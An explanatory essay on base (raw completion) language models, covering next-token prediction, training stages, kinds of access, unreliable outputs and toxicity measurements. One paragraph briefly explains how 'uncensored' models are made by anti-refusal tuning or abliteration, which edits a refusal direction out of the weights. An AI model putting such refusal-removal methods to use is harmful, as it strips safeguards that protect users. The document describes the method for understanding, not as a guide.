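# Why AI companies do not give end users raw text-completion models

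## What a base model is and what it means to expose one

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or part of one) is to come next. Developers first train such a model on a huge body of text from websites, books and code. They call this stage pretraining, and its product is a base model, also known as a raw, pretrained or completion model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that began this way, but their makers trained those models further to answer requests in conversation, and added filters and account rules. Almost no company offers the general public the base model itself.

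AI companies' reasons for not giving end users base models involve safety, reliability, cost, law and competition. Which reasons apply depends on the model and the kind of access.

### Predicting the next token

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the tokens of a text. The probability that a model gives to the whole text is a product with one factor per token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

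Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions, so that this product becomes as large as possible for the texts in the training data. In practice developers minimise the negative logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum of penalties:

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

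If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the whole text is their product, 0.09. The penalties are the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, so the token at 0.2 accounts for two thirds of the total. The total doesn't depend on whether the text is true, useful or decent, so a falsehood gets the same penalty as a fact that the model predicts equally well.

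Continuing text well still requires a range of abilities. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model can only continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" if it has learned how to multiply. They also show the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's assistants, continuing a story about two rival colleagues, which requires keeping track of what each of them wants and believes.

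To generate text, a program runs the model on the prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities the model computes, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the program draws an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The prompt and the generated text form a single document, and nothing in the loop marks the prompt as a request or the rest as a reply.

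Suppose someone types only the line "Which planet has the most moons?" The probabilities of what comes next depend on what kinds of document contain such a line. Some are pub-quiz sheets with the answers on a separate page, and others print each answer under its question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line comes from a bare list of questions 60% of the time and from a list with answers 30% of the time, and that another question follows in 95% of the bare lists and an answer in 90% of the lists with answers. The bare lists contribute 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the probability of another question, while the lists with answers contribute 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the probability of an answer. More quiz questions are therefore the likelier continuation, even if the model has learned that the answer is Saturn. Adding a new line with the word "Answer:" almost rules out the bare lists.

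GPT-3, which OpenAI sold to developers from 2020, was a base model that could continue a request with more requests instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's shortcomings partly to training that taught it to predict the next word rather than perform the user's task. Its sample prompt asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The completion OpenAI printed was four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave much the same example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, and said the system "might well" respond this way. The hedge is accurate because each completion is sampled, so another attempt may come out differently.

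*Before and After Alignment* describes a developer's experience of running the base version of Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, at home. When the developer entered "hello" in Japanese, the model wrote an English review of an anime series. When the prompt was a question followed by "A:", the model answered it, then wrote another question, answered that too, and continued in the same pattern.

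A suitable prompt can make a base model into a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues describe the traditional method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model complete the assistant's turn. One team in 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Andrew Mayne, OpenAI's first prompt engineer, recalls in *Base Models vs Post-Training* that the words "pretend you're a chatbot" could be enough. The model is still predicting how a document continues, but the prompt has made a helpful answer the probable continuation.

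### Four models that people confuse

Developers usually finish pretraining on selected, higher-quality text while shrinking each adjustment to the model, a stage they call annealing or mid-training. They also extend the length of text the model can handle. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form, moves the model towards answers that people rate highly. Further reinforcement learning rewards correct results on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Safety training, which overlaps with these stages, teaches the model to decline some requests.

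The order can vary. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction tuning it first. But the stages explain why "a model without guardrails" can mean several different things.

| Model | Training after pretraining | A lone quiz question | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | May lead to more questions | No training to refuse |
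| Instruction-tuned model | Requests paired with good answers, often followed by preference training | Gets an answer | Depends on the training examples |
| Helpful-only model | Training to follow instructions, including harmful ones | Gets an answer | No intended refusals |
| Assistant with refusals removed | Full assistant training, then an edit or further tuning against refusal | Gets an answer | Once present, now weak or absent |

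Instruction tuning can make a model very good at doing what people ask without training it to refuse any requests. OpenAI warned in 2022 that training its models to follow instructions could make them easier to misuse, and that the remedy would be to have them refuse certain instructions.

That is roughly what a helpful-only model is. AI companies keep such models for their own tests because, when an assistant declines to discuss pathogens, testers learn little about how much it could contribute to a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the versions tested for dangerous capabilities during development included several helpful-only snapshots.

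The "uncensored" models that circulate online are mostly assistants that someone modified after release to remove their refusals. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. Another, nicknamed abliteration, compares the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a direction that tracks refusal, and edits the weights so that the network can no longer use it. Developers sometimes make helpful-only models by the same kind of anti-refusal tuning, so the two categories overlap somewhat. Both are clearly distinct from base models because they take turns, answer questions and stop when they have finished, which a base model hasn't been trained to do. Evidence about how dangerous a helpful-only model is therefore doesn't carry over directly to a base model, or the other way round.

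### Three kinds of exposure

Who can reach a model matters as much as which model it is. Exposing a base model can mean putting it in a consumer application, serving it through a developer interface that accepts free text, or publishing its weights.

In a consumer application such as the ChatGPT website, the user types a message and the company controls everything else. Before the model receives the message, the company wraps it in a chat template, the fixed markers that divide a conversation into turns, and adds its own instructions. Users may be any age, and most have never heard of a base model.

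A developer interface that accepts free text lets the customer's software send any text and get back a continuation. The model still runs on the company's computers, so the company can log requests, filter them, charge for them and close accounts. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to customers this way. OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the documentation page for GPT-3's later replacement, describes base models as "not trained with instruction following" and points most customers to other models. In 2023 OpenAI labelled the interface behind that model, the Completions API, as "legacy" and announced that it had no plans to release new models publicly there. OpenAI then set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and the smaller babbage-002 on its *Deprecations* page, and by mid-November it no longer listed either among its upcoming retirements.

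The interface and the model are separate choices, though. The Completions API also served instruction-tuned models, and anyone can put a chat template around a base model.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the files that hold its parameters, gives up almost all control over the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, tune it and pass it on, and the company can't monitor its use or take it back. Running a small model takes little skill. The Mistral test in *Before and After Alignment* needed one command and a 4.1-gigabyte download.

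A filter on the company's servers can protect people who use the model through an application or a developer interface, but it does nothing for downloaded weights. A model that responds with quiz questions instead of answers will annoy customers, which is a serious problem for a consumer product but hardly matters to a researcher who downloaded a base model on purpose.

### Assistant data in pretraining

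The term "base model" was fairly clear for GPT-3 but has become less so. The training objective is still the same, but the training text is now full of helpful answers, so a model that learns to predict it will tend to produce helpful answers.

Part of this may be accidental. People have been posting chatbot conversations online since late 2022, and the programs that collect training data pick some of them up. But a good deal of it is deliberate, and the best-documented case is the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor text and to write new pretraining text. They also added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining, though they don't say how much. Their stated aim was to improve instruction following. They describe their base models as "pre-trained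 but unaligned to human preferences". The base models did skip preference training, but they had already been trained on plenty of instructions. For the next generation, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team generated pretraining text with Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an assistant model.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models try to answer a question or just continue the text. They gave 500 mathematics questions to base models from several families, at first with no template or other framing, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, classify each response. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often once the researchers wrapped the question in a suitable dialogue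 template.

The opposite happened with the mathematical versions of Qwen2.5. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on bare questions and 23.8% with a few-shot prompt of four worked examples, the traditional way to get answers from a base model. With the template that suited the DeepSeek models, it averaged 0.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on texts that joined questions with their answers, which would make a bare question look like the first half of a familiar document.

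That is a hypothesis, and the test covered only mathematics, but other work fits it. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes an attempt to train base models by reinforcement learning without labelled answers. It worked with Qwen2.5 and failed with Llama 3, whose answers were too inconsistent. The paper attributes the difference to question-and-answer pairs in Qwen's pretraining data. I would be surprised if stray transcripts alone explained Qwen's behaviour, because DeepSeek-V3-Base dates from late 2024, when the web was already full of chatbot text, and it still mostly continued the questions.

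Base models would probably lean somewhat towards the assistant character even without such data. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment on Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers found a direction in the tuned models' internal activity that tracks the assistant character, then shifted the corresponding base models' activity along it. After this shift, the base models tended to complete sentences about their own purpose and traits in the voice of helpful kinds of people. The association with being an AI came mainly from post-training, which suggests that the assistant draws more on helpful people in ordinary text than on chatbot transcripts. This may also partly explain why some base models refuse some harmful requests.

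In the most extreme cases, the distinction between pretraining and instruction tuning nearly disappears. *FineInstructions* (2026) presents a method that turns ordinary pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document, and pretrains 1.8-billion-parameter models only on these pairs. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) covers very small models trained from scratch on about 1.5 billion tokens of chat dialogue alone, with the standard next-token objective. Before any further tuning, these are all base models by the usual definition, even though they have been trained only on requests and replies.

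Labels are therefore a poor guide to how a model was trained. In its 2026 model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen calls it a "pre-trained only model" and says it is meant for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction". But in the same card, Qwen lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" and notes that training covered the control tokens of the official chat template.

The American company Arcee AI has been more explicit. Its *Trinity Large* announcement says that most "base" releases contain some instruction data, and the company published three versions of its 400-billion-parameter model together. Preview is a lightly tuned chat model. Base comes from the full pretraining run of 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a snapshot from the same run after 10 trillion tokens, before annealing and without instruction data. Even TrueBase was probably not trained only on human writing.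 Arcee AI reports more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens in the data for the run, and only 7 trillion tokens of training followed the snapshot. If all the synthetic text was used, at least a trillion tokens of it came before the snapshot.

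## Why a completion model makes an unreliable product

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, but a base model often fails at those too. Even if it has learned the right answer, it may produce something a customer can't use, because the most probable continuation of a request is often not a reply. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes untuned models that repeat the question, add more questions, give background instead of an answer, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

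### What goes wrong with a harmless request

A completion model that repeats the question is making a reasonable prediction, even though it looks like a malfunction. Web pages often print a question twice, as the thread title and at the top of the first post, and people quote it again in their replies. Adding more questions is also a reasonable prediction, for the same reason as in the pub-quiz example.

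If the prompt looks like a conversation, the model may well answer, but then it also tends to write the user's next message. A transcript has two speakers, so after the assistant's turn, the most likely text is another line from the user. A chat product that doesn't catch this will show users a message they never wrote. The invented message also stays in the transcript, and the model treats it as part of the conversation.

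A completion model often keeps writing after it has answered a question. It learns when to stop from the end-of-text token, which in pretraining marks the end of a document, and documents rarely end after one good answer. If 5% of the documents containing a question and its answer ended right after the answer (an invented number), a model that had learned this would stop there about one time in twenty.

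To stop a completion model from writing past its answer, developers set a stop string, and their software cuts the output when that text appears. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) let GPT-3 write until it produced a line break. This works for one-line answers but would cut off a recipe after its title. Cutting at "User:" allows longer answers, but only works if the model labels the next speaker that way rather than starting a new article.

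Continuing past the point where the model should stop is a worse problem when the text includes commands. In *Before and After Alignment*, a developer gave the Mistral 7B base model a Linux terminal session that ended with an unfinished command to display a file. The model made up a file name, then started writing a Python script as the file's contents. Software that lets a model operate a computer has to separate the command to run from the model's guess about the result, but here the model produced both as one stream of text.

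A base model can also give a bad answer when it could have given a good one, because it predicts how a document would continue. If a question looks as though it came from a forum where people guess, the model will probably continue with a guess. People type to chatbots in a hurry, with spelling mistakes and missing context, and a lot of text that looks like that is not very reliable.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) shows how strong this kind of imitation can be. The researchers used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, and placed six sample questions and answers before each request. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 with the correct sample answers, but only 2.13 when the answers were shifted by one place so that each question had the wrong one. Mistral 7B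 v0.2 fell from 7.43 to 1.50 when the sample answers came from unrelated kinds of task. Without any samples, the two models scored 6.25 and 6.52, so bad samples were much worse than none. These samples were deliberately absurd, and a few spelling mistakes would surely do less damage, but the models' knowledge was the same throughout and only the apparent quality of the document changed.

### Loops and gibberish

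The raw output also depends on how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. In the classic study, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

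Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produced repetitive endings in 73.66% of passages. Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable, produced them in 28.94%. Human text had them in 0.28%.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, for nearly every phrase they tried. This is sensible as a prediction, since a text that has printed the same line three times is probably a chorus, a form or spam. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to the training data. These loops correlated strongly with repetition in that data, and became much rarer when they made the model disregard some of the repeated words during training.

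Human writing is also much less predictable than the text to which a model assigns the highest probability. Perplexity measures this unpredictability as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. Under GPT-2 Large, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while greedy text, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, had a perplexity of only 1.50. A program that always looks for the most probable text will therefore produce text that people rarely write.

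Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as in the loop described earlier, almost eliminates repetition but sometimes produces tokens that make no sense. The vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that don't fit at a given point. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up fairly often. For example, if their probabilities added up to 1% at every step, the chance of drawing at least one in 200 tokens would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The model then has to continue text that includes the stray token. In the experiment, text sampled this way had a perplexity of 22.73, and one news story about unicorns in the Andes drifted into talk of "Bolivian Cavalleros".

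Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which cuts off the unlikely tokens and draws from the rest. The program picks a threshold p and finds the smallest set V of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales them:

P′(x) = P(x) / Σ P(v), summing over the tokens v in V, and P′(x) = 0 for every token outside V

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and p is 0.9. The first two add up to only 0.8, so the set also includes the third, for a total of 0.95. The fourth token drops out, and dividing the other three by 0.95 gives new probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The set is larger when more continuations are plausible. With p at 0.95, GPT-2 Large produced repetitive endings in 0.36% of passages, and its text had a perplexity of 13.13, both close to the figures for human text.

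Nucleus sampling fixed the statistics of the text but not its content. One of the samples that Holtzman and colleagues printed begins with stranded whales and drifts to birds. Someone also has to choose the sampling settings. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Mistral 7B v0.2 with different thresholds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). The base model's scores changed a great deal, while those of the tuned version hardly changed. A company that sells raw completions therefore leaves its customers to find settings that matter much less in an assistant.

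### Small changes to the prompt

Few-shot prompts, the traditional way to get answers from a base model, proved erratic in early studies of GPT-3. In one test, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label others. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They also tried different prompt layouts, including web pages and conversations, and some did better on average, but all remained sensitive to the choice of examples.

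The team identified three biases, all of which follow from predicting the next token. First, the model favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. On a test of factual knowledge, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four sample answers, when only 24.7% should have. Second, it favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Third, it favours words that are common in its training data. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into fourteen equally frequent categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

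When "N/A" replaced the review in one prompt, the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing the model's probabilities for each answer by those for "N/A" cancels this bias, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But the method suits tasks with a fixed list of answers much better than open conversation.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether developers could find a good order for the examples in a prompt and keep using it. They tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down. The rank correlation between the orders' scores on the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05, so an order's score on one was almost useless for predicting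 its score on the other. Size helped on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but on telling subjective from objective sentences it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3.

The effect of example order is smaller in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested fourteen open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. For each task, they tried ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2.25 points from changing the examples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about six points, compared with the 39 points of 2021.

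GPT-5 nano, an assistant model, was more sensitive to the order of examples in its prompt than most of the open models, so tuning doesn't remove this weakness. Tuning does make users less dependent on examples, because they can just ask an assistant a question, while a base model often needs examples to give a usable answer at all. Li, Wang and colleagues could usually find a nearly optimal order by testing a few dozen on about 250 labelled questions, but the best order for one mathematics test did no better than average on another. A business can do that testing for a single task it runs every day, but a member of the public can't do it for a new question every few minutes.

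### Long conversations and long prompts

Small failure rates add up over a conversation. Suppose a base model with a good prompt has a 98% chance of keeping to the assistant format in each turn, independently of the other turns. It would then keep to the format throughout a 20-turn conversation about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), so about one in three conversations would break format at some point. For 99% of such conversations to stay in format, the chance of success in each turn would have to be about 99.95%.

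Turns in a real conversation aren't independent. Another orderly turn is more likely after a long, orderly transcript, while a single odd turn raises the chance of more odd ones. Failures would therefore cluster, so fewer conversations would break than the simple formula gives, but each broken one would contain more failures.

The prompt also costs money, because the program sends the examples again with every request. With an illustrative few-shot preamble of 1,500 tokens, a million requests would include 1.5 billion tokens of preamble. At the $2 per million tokens that OpenAI listed for davinci-002, the preamble alone would cost $3,000. Output was priced at the same rate, so 500 unwanted tokens at the end of each response would add $1,000. On the same page, OpenAI listed GPT-4o mini, an assistant model that needs no such preamble, at $0.15 per million input tokens. At those prices, sending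 the preamble once to davinci-002 cost as much as sending 20,000 tokens to GPT-4o mini.

Prompt caching cuts this cost by saving the results of processing the start of a prompt and reusing them when another request begins in exactly the same way. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* lists GPT-4o as the oldest model with this feature, so users of davinci-002 paid full price. For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to store the start of a prompt for at least 30 minutes and, on most of them, 0.1 times the normal rate to reuse it. At those rates, the $3,000 would fall to a little over $300, or about $335 if one request in a hundred had to store the preamble again.

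Caching saves money only if the prefix has at least 1,024 tokens and stays the same from one request to the next, so it doesn't work for a preamble whose examples are chosen to suit each question. A company whose product gets little traffic will also pay repeatedly to store the prefix. For a busy service with one fixed preamble, though, cost is no longer a strong argument against base models.

### Whether a good fixed prompt is enough

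If a company can afford to process a fixed preamble with every message, it could use one and skip the tuning. Lin and colleagues made the best-known case for this. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base version ranked each token it chose. The base version ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two versions differed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However" and "Thank", and differed most near the start of an answer. This suggests that tuning mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

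The comparison makes the base model look somewhat better than it is. At every step, the researchers showed it the chat model's answer so far, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. The two models also differ most in the opening words, which determine whether the text becomes an answer at all.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea directly with a method called URIAL, which places a set of instructions and three fixed, carefully written question-and-answer pairs before the user's request, 1,011 tokens in all. They ran it on 1,000 requests, 800 ordinary and 200 harmful, and used OpenAI models to grade the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With URIAL, the Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Meta's own chat version and 3.33 for the base model with only a simple template. Mistral 7B with URIAL also beat its tuned version,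 4.63 to 4.44, but the smaller Llama 2 7B scored 4.33, below its tuned version's 4.47. Mistral scored almost the same with a different set of three examples, so the method was much less fragile than the few-shot prompts of 2021.

These are good results, though Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning. Most of their requests, however, were single questions. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a large gap on MT-Bench, which follows each request with a second one that builds on the first. OpenAI had also given them research access to the base version of GPT-4.

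| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, base models prompted with URIAL scored about as well as their tuned versions only for the two older models in the table, both from Lin and colleagues' original test. The tuned versions of the later models had improved a great deal, while the prompted base models had not. Over both turns, the GPT-4 base model averaged 6.50 with URIAL, and the tuned version averaged 8.99.

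Some of URIAL's success also came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared, which suppresses repetitive loops. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn without examples and 6.99 with URIAL. The tuned version scored 8.06.

As the number of examples in the prompt grew, first-turn scores stopped rising somewhere between 10 and 30, and second-turn scores fell below those of the base model with no examples. Each example showed a single exchange, and the model apparently copied that too. Two-turn examples recovered some of the loss. Three of them raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.71, still a full point below the tuned version's. But when the researchers trained Mistral on single-exchange examples instead of prompting with them, its second-turn score rose with the number of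 examples, up to 4,000, until it nearly matched the official tuned model's. I find this the most telling result in the study because it means the examples weren't the problem. Similarly, people in OpenAI's 2022 tests preferred its tuned models even to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt.

A more recent paper, *RIDE* (2025), gives the objection some support. Using its method for choosing and rewriting the examples, the Mistral 7B v0.1 base model beat its tuned version on all three of the paper's datasets. But Mistral 7B v0.1 is a 2023 model, and its official tuned version was weak enough that URIAL had already come close to it.

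Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer base models in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. On 100 everyday requests, a separate model that scores answers gave the Qwen3 1.7B base model an average of 1.81 and the Llama 3.2 1B base model −17.96. The scale has no natural unit, but the gap is very large for two models of similar size. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of earlier Qwen models, and if it did the same for Qwen3, that likely explains the gap. The researchers then trained a second model to steer the first where it was uncertain about the next token. In several settings, Qwen3 base models matched or beat their tuned versions with as few as 20% of the tokens steered. A recent base model may therefore need only light help to act as an assistant, but this help came from a second trained model of the same size, which is much more than a fixed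 prompt.

Even the Qwen family isn't dependable. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study, compares tuned models with their base versions. It covers nine base models, which shows that many can do a structured task. The researchers left out a tenth, the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, because it needed too many retries to give valid responses, but they kept its tuned version. Retries are a bigger problem in a live product than in an experiment, because the company pays for each one while the user waits.

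## Harmful output that no one asked for

A base model that responds to a harmless question with three more questions only wastes the user's time, but the most likely continuation of an ordinary prompt can also be an insult, a prejudiced remark, false medical advice or encouragement to self-harm. This happens to people who ask in good faith, so catching malicious users wouldn't prevent it.

### How an ordinary prompt leads to abuse

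A base model's training text includes support forums and scientific papers, but also comment sections, crime novels and advertisements for quack remedies. As in the pub-quiz example, only the prompt indicates which kind of text to continue. Suppose someone writes that they feel worthless and that nobody would miss them. That message could come from a counselling page or from a thread where strangers mock each other.

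Say, with invented numbers, that 95% of the texts containing such a message are supportive and 5% are hostile threads. A cruel reply comes next in 0.1% of the supportive texts and 20% of the hostile ones. The chance of a cruel reply is then:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011

The chance of a cruel reply is about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the hostile threads, even though they are rare. If the program draws a cruel reply, the probability that the text is a hostile thread rises from 5% to about 91% (0.01 / 0.011), and the chance that the next reply is also cruel rises to about 18%. A model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but a good predictor of text has to behave roughly as if it did, so one cruel reply drawn by chance can change the tone of the rest of the conversation.

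Pretraining doesn't discourage a model from changing character partway through a text, because real documents are full of people with different characters. These changes are useful in a text-adventure game such as AI Dungeon, which ran on GPT-3, since stories need villains, but a health service needs the model to keep one character throughout.

Some evidence suggests that the full range of characters is already present in a model before tuning. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had the tuned version of Gemma 2 27B answer questions in the voices of a few hundred characters, then ran the base version on the same answers. In both versions, internal activity varied between characters along nearly the same main directions. Tuning seems to favour one group of similar characters without removing the rest.

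### RealToxicityPrompts

In the classic measurement, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five models without assistant training continue the first half. They scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a Google classifier. They treated the score as the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, and counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

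For each prompt, the researchers drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Their main measure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages it over all N prompts:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σ max(T₁, …, T₂₅)

RealToxicityPrompts reports that GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once in 25 continuations for 50% of harmless prompts and 87% of toxic prompts. Its expected maximum toxicity, the average of each prompt's highest toxicity score across those continuations, was 0.52 for harmless prompts and 0.75 for toxic ones.

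The share of GPT-3's individual continuations that were toxic could be far lower than half. If every continuation of a harmless prompt had the same chance q of being toxic, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.5, so q ≈ 2.7%. The true average must be higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but it could still be a few per cent. That is too high for most products. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for an application.

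Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of the five models to produce at least one extremely toxic continuation. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". An opening quotation mark means that someone else is about to speak, and the model has to predict who.

When the researchers gave the models only a marker for the start of a text, all five passed an expected maximum toxicity of 0.5 within 100 samples. One of the models, CTRL, accepts a code that sets the style of its output. The Wikipedia code made its unprompted text noticeably cleaner, but a dozen words of harmless web text mostly overrode that setting. Under the Wikipedia code, 44% of these harmless prompts still led to toxic text at least once, compared with 50% under the code for ordinary web pages.

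The problem came from the training data. By the same classifier, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, although OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 63,000 of the documents had been shared on forums that Reddit banned or quarantined. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs reduced the share of harmless prompts that led GPT-2 to toxic text only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic documents brought it down to 23%.

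All these figures depend on a classifier with known faults. Gehman and colleagues point out that such systems overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". One cause is that they rely too much on individual words, so they are also likely to overrate news reports that quote a slur, and they can give politely phrased contempt a low score. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with the classifier 80% of the time. *TriEval* (2026) adds that Perspective API can change between versions, which makes old scores hard to reproduce.

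The absolute numbers are therefore uncertain. Comparing a base model with its tuned version is more reliable if the same classifier scores both on the same prompts, since many of its errors will affect both. Even then, if tuning has only stopped the model from swearing, the scores will make the improvement look larger than it is.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Meta published such a comparison in *Llama 2* (2023), which is also dated now. The ToxiGen benchmark measures how often a model produces toxic text about demographic groups. TruthfulQA measures how often its answers are both true and informative on questions that invite common misconceptions.

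| Llama 2 size | Toxic text, pretrained | Toxic text, chat | True and informative, pretrained | True and informative, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% | 50.18% | 64.14% |

Larger pretrained models were more truthful but no less toxic. Tuning almost eliminated toxic text on the toxicity test, but even the best chat version still failed the truthfulness test about a third of the time.

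Meta chose not to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data. It wanted a base model that developers could also tune to detect hate speech, and it worried that heavy filtering would remove text about some groups of people. It also observed that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer tuning examples to become reasonably safe. As a result, Meta said people should deploy the base model "only after significant safety tuning".

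Tuning doesn't automatically reduce toxicity, however. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compares several public instruction datasets on the first Llama model. Before tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version produced toxic text on 85.4% of ToxiGen prompts. The figure was 85.3% after tuning on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks, and 39.2% after tuning on Open Assistant, a set of conversations. The 13-billion-parameter version tuned on Open Assistant scored 5.2%. The effect depends on whether the examples show the model how to respond to ugly material. The figures also depend heavily on the test set-up, since Meta reported 23.00% for the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same benchmark.

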